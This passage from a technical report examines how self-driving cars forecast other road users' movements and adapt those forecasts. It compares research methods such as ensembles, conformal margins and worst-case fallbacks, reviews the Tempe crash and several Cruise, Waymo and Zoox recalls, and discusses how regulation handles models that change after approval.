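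Filos and colleagues trained their models in one town of CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them in CARNOVEL, a set of scenes with features missing from that town. The table shows the percentage of drives that reached the destination without an infraction.

| Method | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| Ensemble, most optimistic network | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
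| Ensemble, average | 84 | 98 | 38 | 65 |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic network | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 |

An ensemble isn't enough by itself, since trusting its most optimistic member gives the worst result at roundabouts. The pessimistic rule and averaging each do better on two of the four tasks, so neither is clearly better. Some gaps are also small compared with the noise. On abnormal turns, the pessimistic rule scores 13 points higher than the single network, but the standard errors are 14 and 11 points.

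Even the best version fails on 58% of roundabout drives. Filos and colleagues therefore added an adaptive variant, AdaRIP, which works as follows:

1. The planner chooses a plan and computes the variance of its scores across the ensemble.
2. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the car asks an expert for a plan and follows it.
3. The car stores the expert's plan with the scene and updates the networks.

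In the experiments, CARLA's autopilot served as the expert. Success on the hardest tasks rose with more demonstrations. However, the expert also drives the car through some of the difficult moments, which could raise the success rate even if the networks learned nothing. Filos and colleagues describe no version that hands control to the expert without updating the networks, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning. They also acknowledge that AdaRIP can forget earlier skills and needs many demonstrations.

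AdaRIP has an easier learning problem than a predictor of other road users, because the expert supplies the right plan immediately.

### Margins that follow recent errors

A planner can also keep its predictor and leave more room around each forecast. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) set a separate margin for each step ahead, using conformal updates like those described earlier. The margin for a forecast ten steps ahead, for example, depends on how accurate the forecasts made ten steps ago were.

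Their safety guarantee covers only the position one step ahead, averaged over time, and assumes that the planner always finds a feasible plan. At the 20 updates per second in their experiment, one step is 0.05 s.

The experiment simulates a drone dodging a frisbee, so it is only indirect evidence about cars. The table compares three ways to set the margin, each with 1,000 simulations and an allowed failure rate of 2.5%. The paper doesn't state the unit of distance.

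| Margin | Planner found a feasible plan | Avoided the frisbee when it had a plan | Average closest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |

The adaptive margin lets the drone pass closer to the frisbee, with a smaller detour. But the planner finds no feasible plan in 16% of cases with the adaptive margin, compared with 3% with the Kalman filter. When the allowed failure rate is 5%, the adaptive method's share of cases without a plan rises to 19.1%. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the size of the margin, and suggest a backup controller for those cases.

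A car can often brake when it has no plan, so the result would usually be delay. Suppose a car 2 m wide has to pass a pedestrian predicted to be 3 m from the centre of its path, which leaves a gap of 2 m. With a margin of 1.5 m, the car can drive past. If a few bad forecasts raise the margin to 2.5 m, it has to move over or wait, even if the pedestrian is standing still. In a city where forecasts stay poor, the margin stays wide and the car may wait every time it meets this situation.

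*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) continues this line of work with two more planning frameworks.

### Falling back to the worst case

Wider margins still rely on the forecast being roughly right. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024), the car ignores the forecast after a warning and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. The warning occurs when predictions within an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold, which conformal prediction sets so that about 4% of normal cases trigger the warning.

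They tested this in a simulated crossing, with 20 runs per method. In the normal case, the pedestrian follows a recorded path. In the other case, which they call "insurance fraud", the pedestrian behaves normally for 1.3 s and then runs at the car.

| Method | Passed a normal pedestrian | Pedestrian runs at the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always trust the forecast | 70% | Collisions |
| Add a margin calibrated on normal data | 60% | Collisions |
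| Always assume the worst case | Consistently blocked | No collisions |
| Switch to the worst case on a warning | 60% | No collisions |

In runs where the car didn't pass, it may have stopped for the pedestrian rather than crashed. The difference between 70% and 60% is only two runs. The failure of the fixed margin, which was calibrated only on normal pedestrians, is more informative. Contreras and colleagues didn't test an adaptive margin like that of Dixit and colleagues, which might have grown in time.

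The conformal threshold controls false alarms but does not control missed warnings. In this experiment, the detector caught 91.3% of abnormal cases and raised false alarms in 4.4% of normal ones. With Trajectron++ and pedestrians from nuScenes, it caught 91.7% of altered trajectories but flagged 13.9% of normal ones. This false alarm rate is higher partly because a single unusual time step is enough to flag a whole trajectory.

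That rate would be a serious problem in a city. If one pedestrian in 1,000 behaved abnormally, the detector would flag about 139 normal pedestrians for each abnormal one, so more than 99% of its warnings would be false. The right response to a warning therefore depends on how much harm that response does when nothing is wrong.

### Which response to a warning

The table compares the options. The entries on costs combine the experiments above with general reasoning.

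| Response | When it takes effect | Cost of a false alarm | Closed-loop evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | Almost at once | A short delay | Not isolated in these studies |
| Widen margins | At once, or after some misses if adaptive | Detours and waiting | Fixed margins failed against a running pedestrian |
| Use a simpler predictor | At once | Worse forecasts of turns and yielding | With RBMPCC, motion rules score 0.748 against MTR's 0.818 |
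| Assume the worst case | At once | The car may be unable to pass anyone | No collisions in 20 runs with a running pedestrian |
| Stop | After the braking distance | Blocked traffic and a risk from behind | Not isolated in these studies |
| Ask a human to drive | Once the human is ready | An interruption | Success rose with AdaRIP, which also updated its networks |
| Update the model | After outcomes arrive | Computing time and possible forgetting | No separate result for predictors of other road users |

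Slowing down lets a car rely on the earliest part of a forecast, where errors are smallest. A car braking at 3 m/s² needs 4.6 s and 32 m to stop from 50 km/h, but only 2.8 s and 12 m from 30 km/h, so at the lower speed it can rely on the first three seconds. The car doesn't need to know what caused the warning to benefit from slowing down.

Switching to a simpler predictor makes sense mainly when the learned one has become less accurate than the simple one. A constant-velocity model isn't trained on any city, so moving to a new city doesn't take it outside its training data, but it still misses every turn. Assuming the worst case accounts for turns but produces very large regions. A pedestrian who could run at 3 m/s might be anywhere within 6 m after 2 s, and for a car at 50 km/h the distance is 28 m. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that their fallback may be too cautious in dense traffic.

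Updating the model usually can't prevent the accident a warning is about, because the car observes the other road user's actual path too late. The update helps in later encounters, when the car may no longer need to slow down or wait. Wang and colleagues likewise treat fallback strategies and adaptation as separate stages. A car could slow down first, collect the outcomes, and return to normal speed only after its updated forecasts have proved accurate.

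Of these responses, only adaptive margins help when there is no warning, and a local custom such as Pittsburgh's left turns may not trigger one.

### How to isolate the effect of adaptation

None of these experiments shows whether updating a predictor of other road users online makes driving safer. Tran et al. and Bouzidi et al. kept their predictors fixed during driving, Contreras et al. switched controllers, and Filos et al. updated a model of the car's own plans.

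A direct test would run the same predictor and planner through the same scenes in an unfamiliar city, with updates on and off. Other road users would have to react to the car, and the simulation would have to account for the updates' computing time. A third version should respond to the same warnings by slowing down instead of updating, because adaptation is worth its complexity only if it gives better safety or travel times than that simpler response.

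The test would also need many more scenes than the 50 in these studies. Detecting a fall in the collision rate from 8% to 4% with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, would take about 550 independent scenes for each version.

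## What deployed vehicles show, and what the rules say about changing models

Researchers can rerun a simulated scene with a different predictor, but much of the evidence about prediction on public roads comes from crashes that an investigator or operator has traced to a wrong forecast. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates some crashes. In a recall, the company reports the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. All the recalls below were software updates to cars that the operators already owned or controlled.

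### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 s before impact and tracked her until the crash, but its forecasts were wrong for most of that time. The table is based on the NTSB's timeline.

| Time before impact | What the system took her for | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
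| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

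Two design choices explain these forecasts. Whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her past positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. It also gave each type of road user a typical goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally follow that lane. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no set goal, so the system could have predicted her crossing only from her speed and direction while it classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

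A correct forecast 3.9 s before impact would have left room to stop, because the car was still 74 m away and braking from 44.8 mph within the system's limits takes about 42 m. There were also failures beyond prediction. Once the system recognised the danger, it withheld braking for 1 s, a feature Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and the NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers.

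Uber changed the predictor to keep a road user's history when their classification changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the braking delay. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car braked more than 4 s before the original impact and avoided her. This is limited evidence for the new predictor, because the new software also classified her correctly as a pedestrian, and because Uber ran the simulation itself on a crash it already knew about.

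The predictor failed because its design left out jaywalking, a common behaviour. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians.

### A bus, a tow truck and a driveway

Later failures involved less common situations. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a driverless car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. As the bus pulled out from a stop, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front. The software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, but the bus was slowing down, so the car braked too late. Claims Journal (2023) reports moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

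Cruise had introduced the faulty feature in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. It fixed the problem with an update to all its vehicles two days after the crash, and later recalled the software in 300 of them.

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck several minutes apart. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane, and didn't stop after the first contact. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo (2024) attributes its software's wrong forecast to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. A vehicle normally moves roughly in the direction it faces and behind whatever is towing it, but the pickup did neither. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles, but it doesn't give the path its software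 predicted or explain how the repair works.

The most recent case most resembles the calibration problems discussed earlier. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 between an empty robotaxi and a passenger car. When another car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, Zoox's software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that it would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The planner chose a path based on that forecast, and above 40 mph the robotaxi could be unable to avoid a collision once the other car stopped. Cars often edge out of driveways, so this situation is much more common than a sideways pickup. If the predictor had assigned a substantial probability to the car stopping, the planner might have chosen a path that was safe either way.

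A wrong forecast can also make a car brake when it doesn't need to. In April 2024, motorcycles hit two Zoox test vehicles from behind after the vehicles braked unnecessarily hard. In one case, Zoox says the software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle riding between lanes. In the other, the car braked for a cyclist beside it. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Zoox argued that neither problem was a safety defect, but it filed a recall report in March 2025.

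Other Zoox recalls involve failures that started outside the prediction model. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers cars that could lose track of a person lying right beside them, and even a better predictor can't forecast the path of a person the car no longer detects. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers unnecessary lane-line crossings near junctions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a Zoox vehicle that drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke in June 2026.

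### What these cases can't measure

These crashes show that wrong forecasts can cause collisions in service, but they don't give a failure rate. Waymo's recall covered 444 vehicles because they had the affected software, whether or not they had made a wrong forecast. The recall report doesn't give the miles driven or the number of tow trucks encountered. A wrong forecast that causes no crash usually leaves no public record.

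The cases also don't compare cities. The crashes happened in Tempe, San Francisco, Phoenix and Las Vegas, but none of the companies blames its predictor's failure on having trained it somewhere else. Zoox comes closest to distinguishing between places. After the Las Vegas crash, it stopped all its driverless cars, then restarted them in areas where the maximum speed was below 40 mph. Zoox accepted the same software on slow roads but not on fast ones, so expanding to faster roads could expose an existing fault even if people drive the same way.

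Apart from the NTSB's investigation, the explanations come from the companies responsible. Cruise and Waymo both described the situation in which the fault occurs but left the cause field on the recall form blank. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the training data contained too few articulated buses or someone wrote a bad rule.

Online adaptation would probably have helped in only some of these cases. The towed pickup is the most promising, because it kept moving in the same odd way. A predictor that learned from each frame might have corrected its forecast if the self-driving car had tracked the pickup for long enough. The car in the driveway showed no sign of stopping until it slowed down, so the predictor would have had nothing to learn from before then. In Tempe, the system would probably have discarded what it had learned each time it reclassified the pedestrian.

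### How operators change a deployed model

In every recall about prediction, the operator fixed the fault with a software update. The table shows how long each fix took, counted from the first crash.

| Fault | When the repaired software reached the cars | Days after the crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise, articulated bus | All cars on 25 March 2023 | 2 |
| Waymo, towed pickup | First cars on 20 December 2023, all by 12 January 2024 | 9 to 32 |
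| Zoox, car in driveway | All cars by 17 April 2025 | 9 |
| Zoox, unnecessary braking | Test cars with safety drivers on 30 July 2024, driverless cars on 7 November | 97 to 197 |

Zoox gives the most detailed account of how it fixed its software. Two days after the Las Vegas crash, Zoox confirmed through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. A day later, it had found the cause, changed the software, and begun testing the change in simulation and on cars with safety drivers. The update passed an internal safety review on 15 April, and Zoox released it over the next two days. Waymo also says it tested and validated its fix before deploying it.

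None of the recall reports mentions a predictor that updates its weights while driving, though this doesn't prove that no operator uses one. The reports rely on every car having a known software version. Cruise identified its 300 affected vehicles from release records, and Waymo's recall applies to software from before a particular release. If each car had learned different weights, a version number would no longer be enough to tell which cars had the fault.

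Less is public about how operators prepare for a new city. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's software could be switched on only along routes that people had first driven to record a detailed map. The NTSB describes the Tempe route as an 11.2-mile loop with a 45 mph limit for automated driving. Uber also had test drivers spend a week learning the local routes with a mentor. These steps deal with roads and supervision, not with how local people drive. The recall reports from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox don't describe collecting local trajectories or retraining the predictor before a launch, so they don't show whether operators already adapt their predictors offline for each city.

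### When a new version needs approval

In the US, Cruise and Waymo changed their software before filing their recall reports. Cruise had updated all its cars nine days before it filed, and Waymo began its update 58 days before. Waymo talked to NHTSA in the meantime, but neither company's chronology mentions NHTSA approving the new software. NHTSA had set no mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems, as NTSB noted in its Tempe report, but it could act when it discovered a defect.

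Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates under this system. Manufacturers must track software versions and check whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, they may need a new or extended approval. The regulation also requires the car to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails partway through.

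This works well for an occasional release, but it is unclear how it applies to a model that changes every frame. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of UN meeting records, the UN working party on automated vehicles held in September 2022 that a new version of AI software needs approval if the software is relevant to type approval, and the representative of the carmakers' association agreed. If every update counts as a new version, a predictor that updates ten times a second would create 36,000 versions an hour. Earlier minutes on GlobalAutoRegs list continuous learning in an individual vehicle, as opposed to a whole fleet, as an issue regulators still had to address.

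In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two versions because countries belong to different agreements. One is a global technical regulation, which countries including the US would adopt into their own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline if it tells the forum why.

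The other is a UN regulation for countries that use type approval, and it isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

Both versions rely more on how the manufacturer manages safety than on fixed pass-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and must monitor its vehicles after release. This approach could better accommodate a model that learns, since a safety case can cover the learning procedure as well as one set of weights. It also requires an authority that can judge the safety case. According to a proposal for a UN group on AI, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs'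 *AI*, approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI for vehicles. The proposed group would write best-practice guidance.

GlobalAutoRegs records that in 2026 the UN working party considered a proposal to add software-identification and update provisions to all the relevant regulations it oversees, and that it asked for the group that drafted the automated driving rules to have three more years to deal with work left over after June 2026.

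Three industry standards give guidance on what a safety argument should cover. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, which fits the towed pickup case. Under this standard, developers should look for hazardous situations they don't yet know about, including after release. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI parts of a vehicle and covers training data and monitoring in use. UL 4600 covers how to build and assess a safety case for an autonomous product, which developers should revise when the product or its surroundings change. None of the three sets a numerical limit on how much a predictor's weights may change.

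Under UL 4600's approach, evidence for a predictor used in Boston may no longer apply in Pittsburgh, even if the weights stay fixed, because the surroundings have changed.

### What a test result still covers

Suppose a developer tests a predictor in 3,000 independent Boston scenes and sees no serious failure. By a standard rule of thumb, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. This bound applies only to the model she tested, in scenes like those in the test. It may not hold for the same model in Pittsburgh, where the scenes are different, or even in Boston if the model has updated its weights since the test.

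An engineer can't test every set of weights an adaptive model might learn, but she can treat the starting weights and the update rule as one fixed program and test that. Similarly, an ordinary tracking filter changes its estimates of a car's position and speed many times a second, and developers don't call each estimate a new version of the software.

How long a model's changes last affects how much driving a test must cover. The online form of the meta-learned last layer resets for each road user, so a single test scene can include all of its adaptation to that road user. T4P carries its weights from one scene to the next, so an error late in a drive may depend on something that happened an hour earlier, and the test has to cover whole drives. Testing on 3,000 one-hour drives takes 3,000 hours of driving, compared with about 17 hours for 3,000 scenes of 20 s each.

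Lasting changes also make crashes harder to investigate. The NTSB could establish which software version the Tempe car had and that the fleet's other cars of the same model had the same system. If a predictor learns on the road, investigators would also need its weights at the moment of the crash, or its starting weights and every observation it had learned from.

### Ways to limit the risk of an update

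One option is to let the weights change but limit how far. In the earlier one-weight example, a single tracking error raised the predicted movement from 1.0 m to 3.0 m per frame. If the developer limits the change to 0.3 m, the same error can raise it only to 1.3 m. The limit also restricts useful learning. If the car really moves 0.2 m per frame, the estimate can fall only to 0.7 m, which leaves an error of 0.5 m per frame.

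A limit on how far the weights can move is easy to interpret when only the last layer changes, because each output is a weighted sum of fixed features. An output can change by at most the length of the feature vector times the distance its weights have moved. If those are 2 and 0.3, the output can shift by no more than 0.6. In a decoder that feeds each step into the next, however, small shifts can build up over the forecast. When the whole network adapts, the effect of a small weight change on the predicted path is even harder to determine.

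Another option is shadow running, in which an updated predictor makes forecasts alongside the approved one but doesn't affect the driving. The car can score both once it has seen where everyone went, and the operator can switch to the new one only if it scores better. This takes more computing and delays any benefit. A better score also doesn't guarantee better driving, because the traffic was responding to a car that used the approved predictor's forecasts. And if a fleet meets a sideways pickup once in several million miles, the updated predictor may not be tested on one before the switch.

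Rollback means keeping the approved weights in the car and returning to them if the updated ones perform badly. It limits how long a bad update can do harm, but it requires some sign that the update is bad. Cruise's faulty feature was in service for ten weeks before it caused a crash, and Cruise reports no other collisions from it. A rollback rule based on average forecast error might well not have been triggered during those ten weeks.

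An operator can most easily fit adaptation into existing practice by adapting the predictor offline with local data, freezing it, testing it in the new city and then releasing it. The operator still has a known version that it can recall, and the predictor can account for the local left-turn custom before the first passenger ride. Like any fixed model, the predictor can't learn anything new until the next release. Separate versions also make a fault more work to fix. An operator with different weights in each of ten cities that found another towed-pickup problem would have to check the repair in all ten.
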